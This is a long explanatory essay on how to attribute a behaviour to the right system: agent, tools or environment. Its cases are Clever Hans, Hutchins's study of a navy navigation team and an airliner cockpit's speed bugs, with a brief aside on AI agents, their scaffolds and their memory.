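# The attribution problem in cognitive systems: which combination of agent, tools and environment produces a behaviour

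## What is the attribution problem?

The attribution problem is how to decide which system produced an observed behaviour and which properties that system must have. It comes up wherever people, instruments and surroundings work on a task together, as when a clerk balances accounts with a ledger or a computer program answers its user's letters. An onlooker who credits the wrong person or thing with the ability behind the result will also guess wrongly about what that person or thing could do elsewhere, and about what to repair after a failure. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins presented the problem to cognitive science, using the navigation team of a US Navy ship as his case. An older case is easier to begin with, because an experimenter settled it.

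### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Hans, kept in a Berlin courtyard, seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolmaster named Wilhelm von Osten, asked for a sum, and Hans tapped out the answer with a forefoot. He also appeared to read, name musical notes and know the calendar. Visitors looked for a trick and found none. Their explanations ranged from real reasoning to smell, magnetism and thought-waves. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, described the experiments that ended the argument.

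Pfungst's main method was to compare Hans's answers when the questioner knew the answer with those when nobody present did. He alternated the two conditions so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the card, but in only 8 per cent of 49 trials when only Hans could see it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

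Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and trials with large blinders showed that he got it by sight. He answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less clear because Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted those doubtful trials as trials without sight. On Pfungst's figures, that would have wrongly suggested that Hans could answer about 53 per cent of questions correctly without seeing the questioner.

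Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked upwards involuntarily, and Hans stopped. The jerk was so small that spectators who hadn't been told to look for it never noticed. Pfungst then gave the signals deliberately. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14 times.

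Producing a correct answer in hoofbeats took both the questioner, who knew the sum, and the horse, which tapped without knowing it. The questioner did not realize he was supplying anything beyond the question.

### The charge against cognitive science

Hutchins argued, in effect, that students of the human mind had made von Osten's mistake about people. In his summary of the book's last chapter, on UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9* course page, he writes that mainstream cognitive scientists assumed socio-cultural systems have the same cognitive properties as the people in them. He argues that this led to a theory in which symbols inside the head are the basic machinery of thought. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he later called this a "fundamental category error", in which researchers mistook what a person does in interaction with a social and material world for a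 property of something inside the person.

The philosopher Matthew Brown uses long multiplication as an example. Many people can multiply two large numbers with pencil and paper, but very few can do it without them. The person recalls small products, writes digits in columns and looks at what is already there. The paper keeps the columns straight and holds the partial results. Multiplying large numbers is a real ability, and it belongs to the person and the paper together.

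An observer can make two mistakes. The first is to credit a real property to the wrong system, for instance by saying that a person alone can multiply seven-digit numbers when the person needs pencil and paper to do it. The second is to invent a property that nothing has, such as a mental sheet of columns and carried digits, to explain how the person could do it alone. The first mistake usually leads to the second, because an observer who credits the ability to the person alone then needs a mechanism inside the person to explain it.

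The Berlin onlookers credited the horse, Hans, with an ability to add that was really the questioner's, and then with other mental abilities to match. When the questioner's head-jerk came slightly late, Hans had already begun another tap and drew his hoof back, which spectators saw as the horse catching its own mistake. Hans also tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and many took this for high intelligence. According to Pfungst, von Osten simply bent lower for large numbers, and the angle of the questioner's body set the pace. Von Osten supposed that the horse could hear a question spoken only inwardly. Even if we credit the addition to the horse and questioner together, we have to discard all of these supposed abilities.

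Hutchins has a more serious example about human beings, which Bruno Latour quotes in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996). If we assume that technology comes from cognitive ability, and that cognitive ability can only lie inside individual minds, then any difference in technology between two societies will look like "evidence of advanced and primitive mind". The societies' tools do differ, but we have to invent a primitive mind to explain the difference only because we assumed that the explanation must lie inside individuals.

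The charge against a whole discipline is much harder to establish than the facts about one horse, because Pfungst could blindfold Hans, but nobody can remove a person's culture and test what remains. Hutchins also concedes that his view needs an account of how cognitive properties arise from the interaction of person and world, and that *Cognition in the Wild* gives a "profoundly incomplete" one. Unlike Hans, some animals may gain an ability from human company, not just the appearance of one. *The role of cultural practices in the emergence of modern human intelligence* (Hutchins, 2008) discusses chimpanzees that enter into shared practices with human experimenters, and these practices appear to enable the chimpanzees to think with symbols.

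### The ant and the beach

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a simpler version of the problem in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves takes a path full of detours, though it may only be heading roughly for home and turning aside at obstacles. The complexity of the path comes from the sand, and on a smooth floor the same ant would walk more or less straight. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might credit the ant with an elaborate plan.

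In a passage excerpted on the Chinese book site Douban, Hutchins agrees that watching the ant teaches us more about the beach than about the ant's insides, but he sees no reason to "pack up and leave the beach". People build the surroundings in which they think, so a study of human thinking has to include charts, columns of figures and whatever else they have built.

The opposite error is to draw the system too wide, for example by crediting the beach with the walking. It is an easy error to make after learning to avoid the first. Hans had a remarkable ability of its own. The horse responded accurately to movements that trained observers struggled to see, at distances of up to three and a half metres and with a reaction time that Pfungst put at about 0.3 seconds. Although the horse and its questioner did the sums together, the eyesight was the horse's alone. The crowd did not belong in the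 system either. When Pfungst, who did not know the answers, put 21 problems to Hans in front of some twenty people who did, the horse got two right.

In *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins repeats the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that the boundary of a system should be drawn so that it does not leave things inexplicable. The rule works well against a boundary that is too narrow, such as one around the horse alone, which leaves the 98 per cent unexplained. It helps less against a boundary that is too wide, because a larger system will nearly always contain the explanation somewhere.

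One proposal is that abilities normally belong to the wider system. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that an agent's performance will generally not survive changes in its context, which includes its environment, other agents, and tools such as language. They conclude that the disposition belongs to the "agent-in-context" and not to the agent alone. The premise seems right, but the inference is weaker. A match will not light without oxygen, yet we call the match itself flammable, not just the match and air together. An agent's ability can likewise depend on its context and still belong to the agent. Cases like the sums, where the context does part of the work, favour Barack and Jaegle's view.

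### Three questions that look like one

"Who did it?" runs together three questions, and much confusion about attribution comes from answering one of them with evidence for another.

*What caused the behaviour?* Each of Hans's answers had many causes, including the question, the questioner's forward lean and head-jerk, the years of training, and the bread and carrots that rewarded him. Daylight was another. Pfungst noticed that the answers grew less accurate towards evening, as one would expect of an animal reading small movements.

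*What is part of the system that produced it?* Daylight was a background condition. The behaviour needed it as a cause, but hardly anyone would call it part of the system that did the sums. The questioner's head looks like a component, a part whose activity helps make up the behaviour. This difference is easy to see but hard to explain, and some doubt that there is a fact about what belongs to the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether anything counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, including which system one picks out and what one treats as its inputs and outputs, and that these commitments are arbitrary. This is partly right, since Pfungst could choose whether to study the horse alone or the horse and questioner together, but once he had chosen the horse, whether it could add was not up to him.

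*How much did each part contribute?* Removing each part in turn and measuring the loss doesn't give shares that add up to the whole. Hans read 98 per cent of the cards correctly with an informed questioner and 8 per cent with an uninformed one, so removing the questioner's knowledge loses 90 points. Removing the horse loses all 98, because without him there are no taps. The two losses total 188 points, nearly twice the original score. An improvement over time can also be credited to the wrong part. In the second half of Pfungst's own sessions, correct responses for the number 7 rose from 53 to 96 per cent. Pfungst attributed the rise to the experimenter getting better at giving the signal, not to the horse learning. Von Osten, who already had years of practice, showed no improvement in his results with the same horse.

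Blame is a separate matter from attribution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the agent that caused an outcome from whoever authorised the action, and von Osten caused an illusion in good faith. Machine learning also uses the word "attribution" more narrowly. Gabriele Sarti (2026) explains in a lecture that an input attribution method scores each element of a trained model's input for its relevance to the output. The model's boundary is then already fixed, so the question of which system to study does not arise.

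### Levels of description

Misattribution is easy partly because the same behaviour is consistent with several mechanisms. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, which Toon (2014) explains in *Friends at last?* when discussing Hutchins's ship. The computational level covers what the system computes. The representational level covers the form of the inputs and outputs and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical things that carry out the procedure.

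Von Osten believed that his horse did the arithmetic alone, but Pfungst found that the answers came from the horse and the questioner together. The two accounts are the same at the computational level, because in both, two numbers go in and their sum comes out as taps. They differ at the algorithmic level. In von Osten's account, the horse holds two quantities and combines them. In the real arrangement, the questioner holds the total and the horse follows something closer to "tap until the head goes up". The implementation consists of the questioner's neck and the horse's eye and foreleg. Correct answers alone could not distinguish the two accounts, so Pfungst tested the horse with blinders on and with cards the questioner had not seen.

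Distributed cognition is Hutchins's approach of studying cognitive processes across people, tools and surroundings without fixing the boundary in advance. Toon reads it as a claim about implementation. On this reading, the procedure that finds the ship's position runs on the whole crew and its instruments rather than in any one person's head. This fits the ship, but with Hans, moving the boundary changed the procedure as well as the hardware, and there is no reason to expect procedure and hardware to stay neatly separate in other cases.

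### Models, scaffolds and agents

The same question now comes up daily about software. Suppose someone asks an assistant program to move a dental appointment to a free afternoon next week. The program's core is a *model*, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a calendar by itself. It relies on a *scaffold*, or harness, an ordinary program that gives it instructions, runs the calendar searches it requests, returns the results, keeps notes from earlier conversations and controls when the process stops. An *AI agent* is the model and its scaffold acting over many steps in an environment, which here includes the calendar and the dentist's booking page.

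Suppose the agent picks Thursday, the one afternoon the user can no longer manage. The user concludes that the model does not listen, but the model may have sensibly followed a note from last spring, "prefers Thursdays", that the scaffold gave it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns of this confusion in more serious settings, where operators may retrain a model when they should quarantine its stored memory. In the scheduling example, retraining would be expensive and would leave the outdated note in place.

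Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises checking the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent that writes software, because a faulty test can make a working program look broken. Von Osten's undersized blinders also made for a faulty test, but they made the horse look more capable than it was.

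## How does a navigation team find a ship's position?

Pfungst could separate the horse from its questioner by experiment. Hutchins had no such control over a warship at sea, so he recorded who read each number, who wrote it down and what the next person did with it.

### The ship and the recordings

In November 1980 Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to find out what the operators of its steam plant knew. He spent his last hours there on the navigation bridge, logging engine and helm commands as the ship came in to dock, but the navigation team interested him more. He began the navigation project in earnest in the summer of 1984, when he was a civilian psychologist at a Navy personnel laboratory in San Diego and had years of experience navigating racing yachts. At first he meant to study how individuals think at work. He didn't see how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a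 group until after his first study period at sea.

The book follows its main ship, the *Palau*, an amphibious helicopter transport, through San Diego harbour. The ship's name and the sailors' names are pseudonyms, but the conversations come from audio recordings. *Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, describes observations aboard several ships, with audio recordings from two of them and both audio and video from another. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum, a mariner writes that Hutchins describes the work as it was on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. The mariner adds that a second team, which Hutchins leaves out, plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time as a comparison and a back-up.

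One person navigates for most of a voyage. A team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, because the work can then be too much for one person. Merchant ships carry fewer people, and *Piloting*, a chapter of Bowditch, the standard American navigation manual, notes that a civilian navigator must often take the bearings and plot them alone. The *Palau*'s team had up to ten members, who usually repeated the whole procedure every three minutes.

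### The fix cycle

A *fix* is a position that navigators find by combining several measurements made at the same moment. Here the measurements are *bearings*, the directions of landmarks in degrees clockwise from north, so 090 is east. Hutchins describes the procedure as a series of *representational states*, which are states of a medium, such as a dial, a voice or a pencil line, that carry information the task needs. Each step turns one such state into another.

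Suppose the ship is at (0,0) on a grid marked in nautical miles, with east to the right and north at the top. Nobody aboard knows this yet. The chart shows a lighthouse at (0,4), a water tower at (3,0) and a church spire at (3,3).

*Choosing landmarks.* The plotter, who works at the chart table, and the bearing recorder start from a pencil mark showing where they expect the ship to be at the next fix. They want three landmarks whose bearing lines will cross at steep angles, because a shallow crossing turns a small error in a bearing into a large error in position. Hutchins saw navigators try out a choice by just looking at the chart, drawing lines with a finger about half a metre above it, tracing them on its surface, or laying the edge of a plotting tool roughly in place. In our example the lighthouse and tower lines will cross at a right angle, and the spire's line will cut both at 45 degrees.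 The step ends when the names of the three landmarks are spoken aloud.

The names of the landmarks to be sighted go by telephone to two pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship. Each has an alidade, a sight with a vertical hairline set over a scale that a gyrocompass keeps aligned with true north. To take the bearing of a spire on the shore, for example, the operator lines up the hairline with it and, at the announced moment, reads 045 from the scale. Seifert and Hutchins write that the bearing may be nothing more than those three digits to the operator. Everyone has to read at the same moment because the ship is moving. At 15 knots (nautical miles per hour), it covers more than eight yards a second, so a bearing taken ten seconds late is taken from a position over 80 yards further on.

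The operator reports the number by speaking its digits into the telephone. The number stays the same, but the medium changes from marks on a scale to sounds on the line. Unlike the marks, the sounds are gone a second later.

In the pilothouse the recorder hears "zero four five", writes it in the bearing log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The bearing is now in writing, so the plotter can consult it at any time.

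*Plotting.* The plotter turns the digits back into a direction with a hoey, a protractor with a long arm. *Hoey Position Plotter*, a published description of the instrument, describes a semicircular celluloid disc with a jointed arm, a brake and a scale that lets the user set the arm to any bearing without calculating. The plotter sets the arm to 045, lays its edge through the spire on the chart, squares the base with the chart's north and draws a pencil line near the ship's expected position. The ship must be somewhere on that line, which navigators call a *line of position*. The plotter repeats this for the other two bearings, producing three lines in all.

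In coordinates, the lighthouse's bearing of 000 puts the ship on the line x = 0. The tower's bearing of 090 puts it on y = 0, and the spire's bearing of 045 puts it on y = x. All three lines pass through (0,0), so the plotter fixes the ship's position there.

*Projecting.* The plotter measures the distance from the previous fix to this one, works out the ship's speed and extends its track to the time of the next fix. If the previous fix was at (0,−0.75), the ship is heading north at 15 knots and should be at (0,0.75) three minutes from now. The plotter marks this projected position in pencil, and the team starts from it when choosing the next landmarks. The plotter can also use it to predict the next bearings. If the team keeps the same landmarks, the three bearings should be close to 000, 104 and 053, so a report of 153 for the spire would immediately look wrong.

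Meanwhile another sailor reads the depth of the water from a fathometer and records it. In his review of the book for the *Review Symposium*, Charles Bazerman writes that the senior members of the team may understand everyone's work, but nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

### Why three lines?

Two lines are enough to give a position. The third is there to show up mistakes.

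Suppose the operator reports 046 for the spire instead of 045. The plotted line still passes through the spire but is turned by one degree. The spire is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 nautical miles from the ship, so the line misses the ship by 4.24 × tan 1° ≈ 0.074 nautical miles, or about 150 yards. It crosses the lighthouse line about 210 yards north of the ship and the tower line about 215 yards west of it. The three lines now enclose a triangle whose longest side is about 300 yards, instead of meeting at a point.

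If the plotter had used only the lighthouse and the spire, the two lines would have crossed 210 yards from the ship's real position, and nothing on the chart would have looked wrong. The triangle shows that there is an error, but not which of the three lines is at fault.

Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but corrected virtually all of them before the errors left the team. They give no figures for the rate. Someone who saw only the finished positions would have wrongly concluded that each sailor hardly ever made mistakes, when that accuracy belonged to the team as a whole.

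Besides the triangle, their explanation includes the sailors' experience. Sailors start by taking bearings and move towards the chart table as they gain experience, which is also the path the data follows. A plotter who sees a bad bearing has taken bearings before and can often guess what went wrong. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator whose only job is to watch for errors.

The operators miss some errors they could catch because they treat their job as reading a meter. Seifert and Hutchins suggest replacing the partial scale with a display of the full 360 degrees, so that operators would think of a bearing as a direction and notice an implausible one. But they also note that an operator who knows roughly what number to expect may read that number whether or not it is there, which makes the bearing less useful as an independent check.

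### What a tool changes

Navigators on the *Palau* calculated the ship's speed with a shortcut called the *three-minute rule*, which Hutchins (2010) explains in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*. A ship's speed in knots is the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. If a navigator measures 1,500 yards between two fixes three minutes apart, the ship's speed is 15 knots. Without the rule, the navigator would have to divide 1,500 by 2,000 to get 0.75 nautical miles, divide 3 by 60 to get 0.05 hours, and then divide 0.75 by 0.05.

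The navigator opens a pair of dividers, a two-pointed instrument like a compass without a pencil, until its points rest on the two fixes. He carries the dividers to the yard scale printed on the chart and puts one point on zero. The other point falls at 1,500. He ignores the last two zeros and reads 15. (A nautical mile is really about 2,025 yards, so the true speed is about 14.8 knots, which is close enough.)

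A navigator who finds the ship's speed with dividers and a rule of thumb does no division. He needs to set two points precisely and move them without changing the gap, so a test of his long division would reveal little about how well he finds the speed. The example supports the claim in UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, a guide for students reading the book, that it is misleading to talk of tools amplifying abilities.

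The navigator also doesn't need to know why the method works. Hutchins remarks that virtually all ship navigators can use the three-minute rule, but few know the reason for it. Many would be unable to do rapid mental division or explain how yards and minutes convert into knots, though an onlooker who saw them get the right answer within seconds might credit them with the first skill, or at least the second. The conversion depends on a lucky fit between units of distance and time that were chosen long before the ship sailed.

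The dividers and scale can't produce the answer alone either. The navigator can read the same gap against the same scale as 1,500 yards or as 15 knots, and only his training and his purpose at that moment determine which.

Good tools also don't help a person who has set up the wrong problem. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice whose ship was due west of its harbour at noon. He was asked how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He used dividers to measure how far the ship could travel in an hour, stepped off four of those lengths from the harbour and marked the spot. If the ship made 10 knots and was 10 miles out, his mark would be 40 miles from the harbour. The ship would get there at three o'clock and reach home at seven. To be back by four, it would have to turn round 25 miles out, at half past one. The novice handled the dividers competently, but a more experienced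 sailor looking on saw that the plan could not work.

### People as parts of a computer

Hutchins describes some of the team's social arrangements in the vocabulary of computer engineering. Toon stresses that he means this literally.

The *phone talkers* are sailors stationed at the ends of the ship's telephone lines. They take messages and pass each one on when the recipient is free. Hutchins, as Toon explains, describes them as buffers, the computing term for stores that hold data until the receiving part is ready. Without a phone talker, a report that arrived while the plotter was drawing a line would either interrupt him or be lost.

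The log also works as a buffer, since the operators and the plotter can each work at their own pace. It stores the bearings and filters out the rhythm in which they arrived, which the plotter doesn't need.

In a third case, Chief Richards told a sailor named Smith to watch the fathometer, a depth gauge, and report when the water became shallower than 20 fathoms (120 feet). Smith's task was like what programmers call a daemon, a process that waits for some condition and then acts. The order turned a gauge and a spare sailor into a shallow-water alarm. The chief set the threshold, so neither Smith's eyesight nor the gauge can explain why a warning would come at 20 fathoms rather than 15.

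These engineering descriptions are useful because they help us predict where the work will go wrong. If the phone talker is overloaded, for example, messages should start to arrive late or go missing, as they do when a buffer is full. Hutchins acknowledges that engineering terms do not cover everything, since rank and personal relations also affect who talks to whom and how. He also simulated communities of small neural networks on a computer and found that more communication between them did not always produce better results. Whether any of this justifies saying that the team itself *thinks* is a separate dispute.

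### The same computation in a canoe

Navigators in Micronesia traditionally sailed between islands out of sight of land without charts or instruments. Hutchins compares their method with the *Palau*'s using Marr's three levels: what a system computes, how, and with what physical parts.

At the top level he finds no difference. A bearing, or a distance from a known place, narrows the ship's position to a line, and two such constraints narrow it to a point. On his account, every form of navigation combines constraints of this kind.

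On the *Palau*'s chart, the land stays still and the ship moves across it, whereas the Micronesian navigator treats the canoe as stationary while the sea and the islands move past. He measures progress by the changing direction of a reference island off to one side, which he judges against the points where stars rise and set. The island is usually below the horizon and may not exist. Bird sightings can also indicate how far the canoe is from land.

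In the earlier example, the bearing of the water tower changed from 090 to 104 as the ship went from (0,0) to (0,0.75). The *Palau*'s plotter would say that the ship had moved 1,500 yards north. A navigator using the Micronesian scheme would say that the tower had slipped back by 14 degrees. Both describe the same event, and each has what he needs for his next decision.

Hutchins argues that picturing the islands as moving simplifies the navigator's problem, because the motions of canoe, islands and stars then fit into one framework. He acknowledges that he never sailed with these navigators, worked from what was known of their practices, and "cannot be sure" he is right. However, early Western visitors to the Pacific recorded island navigators drawing maps in the sand when asked, so the lack of a chart in the canoe doesn't mean they couldn't picture islands as fixed.

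Even so, the comparison shows that someone who can find a position at sea is not necessarily using a chart, whether on a table or in the head.

At the lowest level, ten people and their instruments carry out the *Palau*'s method, while the canoe's depends largely on one trained navigator. UC San Diego's guide adds that a part of the team's implementation is the whole task for the sailor who does it. "Read the scale at the mark and report the number" describes how the team gets a bearing, but for the pelorus operator it is the computation to be done, and we can ask in turn how the operator's eyes, memory and alidade accomplish it.

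### When the gyrocompass failed

As one of the ships entered a narrow channel, its main gyrocompass stopped working. Until then the alidade had given true bearings that the plotter could use directly. Now the operators could measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow, and the crew had to work out the rest from a magnetic compass. Hutchins gives the correct formula:

TB = C + D + V + RB

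TB is the true bearing that the plotter needs, C is the ship's heading by magnetic compass, and RB is the landmark's bearing relative to the bow. The other two terms correct the compass reading. *Variation*, V, is the angle between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. *Deviation*, D, is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes. It changes with the heading, and sailors look it up on a card posted near the compass.

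Suppose the compass heading is 208, the deviation is 3 and the variation is 14. Adding them gives a true heading of 225, which is south-west. If the spire is directly astern, its relative bearing is 180. Adding that to the true heading gives 405, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives the spire's true bearing, 045.

The crew tried several ways of computing C + V + RB and plotted 38 lines of position, roughly a dozen fixes, before anyone realized that deviation was missing from the sum.

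The triangle test is much worse at catching an error like this than a misread scale, because the error affects all three bearings equally and the test mainly detects disagreement between them. In the example, leaving out the 3 degrees of deviation turns the bearings into 357, 087 and 042. The lines then form a triangle whose longest side is about 150 yards, half as long as when a single bearing was off by one degree. Yet the whole triangle lies nearly 500 yards from the ship. The triangle's size also depends on where the landmarks are and on any other errors. On the real ship the triangles became large, and the plotter complained loudly about how "monstrous" they were.

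The failure also upset the division of labour. Each bearing had needed no arithmetic but now needed three additions, making nine for each three-bearing fix. The crew could cut this to five because C, D and V are the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment. Adding them together once takes two additions, and adding the total to each relative bearing takes three more. But this saves work only if the person who has the total needs it next or can quickly pass it to whoever does, so the order of the additions and the division of jobs have to fit each other.

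*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the crew's new division of mental labour arose without deliberate planning, as each person adjusted to what looked like the demands of his own job. People usually assume that an outside designer or a member of the group thinks up such changes, and some of the crew's other responses did appear to be deliberate. Hutchins concludes that the organization itself discovered the solution before any of its members did, though they may have come to understand it afterwards. Bazerman points out in his review that the improvised procedure soon settled into a routine.

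The evidence for this is a close study of one incident. Hutchins had recordings of what the team said, and nobody mentioned a plan. That does not prove that nobody had one, but it is better evidence than silence usually is, because several busy people would find it hard to set up an arrangement without talking about it. "Discovered" is a stronger word than the evidence requires. A workable pattern arose and persisted without anyone designing it.

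### Who found the missing term?

The missing deviation term is another matter, because one man found it, and the recording shows roughly when. Hutchins reconstructs the moment from video.

The plotter's three lines formed an unacceptably large triangle, and he had already checked each one. He laid the hoey along one line, held it at the landmark with a finger and turned it slightly clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller. He did the same with the second line. Then he said the third bearing aloud, "one two zero", picked up the hoey and began to push its arm towards 120 on the scale. He drew a sharp breath and stopped. "I know what he's doing!" he said to himself. He went to the card by the compass, came back saying "add three to everything", and replotted the lines with 3 degrees added to each, which made the triangle smaller.

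In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins treated the episode as a series of computations, and he later admitted that this failed to explain how the plotter made the discovery. The sums the crew had been trying were not getting closer to the answer. His 2010 explanation includes the plotter's hand movements. Turning clockwise on a protractor means moving to larger numbers. The plotter had just made two small clockwise turns and was looking at the scale, ready to make a third. On Hutchins's account, the feel of the turn and the sight of the numbers then combined into the idea of adding a small number to every bearing, which is how a navigator corrects for deviation.

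The video shows the movements, but the combining of touch and sight is conjecture, as Hutchins says. It fits the timing well, but so does the more ordinary explanation that a frustrated expert went through the possible causes in his head and reached the right one while his hands were busy. One recording isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Hutchins also notes that "remembered" would be as accurate as "discovered", since every navigator already knows about deviation. Throughout the 38 lines, the knowledge was in the plotter's memory and on a card by the helm, but the team behaved as though it were unavailable.

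The bearing timer, the sailor working with the plotter, heard the instruction and asked whether they were adding three because the bearings were now relative to the bow. The plotter said no, it was because of the south-westerly heading. The team had been about to use a correct procedure while one member was wrong about why it was correct. He could still have added three and produced good bearings until the ship turned and the deviation changed.

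### What each candidate system explains

Hutchins accepts that the right system to study is one whole person for some questions and only part of a person for others. We can try this out on the ship.

To explain why an operator reported 046 when the spire was at 045, we need to look only at that sailor at that moment, who may have been tired or hurried. We also need to look at only one person to explain the bearing timer's mistaken theory about the extra three degrees, since nobody else held it.

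We can explain how a navigator gets from 1,500 yards to 15 knots without dividing only if we consider the dividers, the scale and the three-minute rule as well as the navigator. If Hutchins's account of the plotter's hands is right, we also need to include the hoey to explain the plotter's sudden insight about deviation, because the plotter was thinking partly with it.

Neither of these systems can explain why a wrong bearing so rarely reached the officer directing the ship, or how a new, unplanned division of labour appeared. Those facts depend on how the team's members were connected. If the plotter moved to a merchant ship with no recorder or bearing takers, he would still be quick with a hoey, but he would no longer have most of the colleagues who had been catching the errors.

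Even the whole team is sometimes too small a unit to explain how the ship's position is found. The radar plotters worked elsewhere in the ship and had no part in the visual fix, but in sudden fog they would have supplied the position.

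## Is it the team that thinks, or only its members?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the *Palau*'s sailors were thinking and that it took all of them to find the ship's position. They disagree about whether the team also did any thinking of its own. Hutchins held that it did. According to Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, he credited the team as a whole with perceiving, remembering, detecting errors, reflecting on itself, and even showing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Hutchins based his case partly on a claim about where psychologists got the idea that the mind is a computer.

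### From squared paper to the inside of the head

In 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. *On Computable Numbers*, which Alan Turing published that year, describes what such a person does. The person works on paper ruled into squares, looks at a few symbols at a time and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. The symbols and the state together determine whether the person next writes or erases a symbol, looks at a nearby square or changes state. To add 47 and 38, the person sees 7 and 8, writes 5 and enters the state "carrying one". Seeing 4 and 3 in that state, the person writes 8. Turing added that the person could leave at any point after writing a note on how to continue, so the note could replace the state of mind. An imaginary machine with a paper tape could follow the same steps, and digital computers descend from that idea.

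In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that cognitive scientists lost sight of the person when they modelled the mind on the computer. The system that calculated in Turing's description was a person with a pencil, paper and a set of rules that other people had worked out over centuries. The computer reproduced what happened to the symbols, but not the eye that found the right square or whatever went on in the brain behind it. Psychologists who later adopted the computer as their model therefore put a description of the whole system, including the paper, inside the person's head.

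Latour, writing in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, uses Hutchins's phrase for this, "mental surgery", and explains why the argument is unusual. Critics of artificial intelligence commonly grant that computers model abstract reasoning but complain that they leave out the body and the emotions. Hutchins doesn't grant even that computers model a person's abstract reasoning. He thinks a computer is a fair model of a navigation team passing numbers along but a poor model of any sailor's mind.

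Another navigational instrument makes the distinction clearer. If a ship covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, the three-minute rule is no help. The navigator can use a nomogram, a card with three printed scales for time, distance and speed. He lays a straight edge across 7 minutes and 4,000 yards and reads the speed, about 17 knots, where the edge crosses the third scale. The calculation is

speed = 0.03 × distance ÷ time = 0.03 × 4,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 17.1

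The scales are logarithmic, so equal lengths along them represent equal ratios, and lining up the edge has the same effect as multiplying and dividing. As with the dividers, the navigator does no division himself. In *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins insists on separating the skills a person needs to use such a device from the computation the person achieves with it.

In *Science as socially distributed cognition*, Brown quotes a 1987 passage by David Rumelhart and other neural network researchers, who thought that the brain works more by recognizing patterns than by applying logical rules. They asked how people could then do mathematics or logic at all. They suspected that we can because we make physical representations, such as written numerals, and manipulate them in simple ways to solve hard problems.

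The story about Turing is a weaker argument about the mind than it first looks, because a model that began as a description of a clerk with paper might still be true of the clerk's brain. Hutchins accepts that people process symbols internally but denies that this is the basic machinery of thought. He holds that "symbols are in the world first and only later in the head". In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of Hutchins's book, Shalizi finds nothing in the ship material that an orthodox cognitive scientist would have to reject. He suggests that someone like Herbert Simon could use the same facts to illustrate the orthodox view, since the best way to divide up a calculation depends on what each individual finds easy. The history does remove one reason for believing in an inner symbol-processor, since the symbols we see people reasoning with are usually on paper or some other external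 object.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins's most detailed argument that a system can have a mental ability of its own is in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, a paper about the crew of an MD-80 airliner.

An airliner's wing suits fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends *slats* from the front edge of the wing and *flaps* from the back, which makes the wing larger and changes its shape. If the plane slows too much before the crew extends them, it may stall, meaning the wing stops producing enough lift. If the crew extends them at too high a speed, the air puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore has to make each change close to a particular speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

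About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a gauge. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds, so he opens a booklet of speed cards to the page for 122,000 pounds and props it up where both pilots can see it. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats extended and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. He reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot slides four black markers, called speed bugs, round the rim of his own airspeed dial to those four speeds. A fifth marker inside the dial, called the salmon bug because of its colour, shows the speed the crew is currently aiming for.

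Ten or fifteen minutes later the plane begins to slow. As the needle drops towards the marker at 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves a lever to the matching label. They do the same at the next marker.

The markers let the flying pilot watch a needle approach a mark instead of having to remember the speeds, read the needle against the scale and compare one number with another at the busiest time of the flight. He no longer needs to know that the mark is at 152, though he does need to remember which flap setting it stands for, because the dial doesn't show it. On the final approach he only has to see whether the needle is lined up with the salmon bug.

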